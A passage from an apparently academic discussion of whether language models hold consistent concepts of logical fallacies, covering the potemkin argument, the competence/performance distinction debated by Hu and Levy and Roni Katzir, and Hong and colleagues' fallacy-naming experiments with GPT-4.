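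A concept should carry over from one use to another. If a model labels a fallacy differently when writing than when judging, it may have two separate skills rather than one concept. According to the potemkin argument, models can also pass tests designed for people and still fail in ways that people would not.

Hu and Levy suggest distinguishing a model's competence, the information in its probabilities, from its performance, its answers to prompts. But without a clear measure of competence, any wrong answer could be explained away as poor performance. The linguist Roni Katzir, whom they quote, rejects the distinction for language models. He thinks a model's behaviour directly reflects its competence, because extra time or resources would not help it as they help people. Hu and Levy point out that examples in the prompt or written-out reasoning can correct a model's errors, which suggests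 that some failures come from the test conditions.

A claim about what a model knows is easier to test if it names the fallacy and the task. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, models were much better at naming some types of fallacy than others, and among the informal fallacies, most did worst on ambiguity. Behavioural evidence is enough to test whether GPT-4 can distinguish False Equivalence from Hasty Generalization in clearly worded sentences, but testing whether it used its concept of False Equivalence to write the spike-protein premise requires evidence from inside the model.
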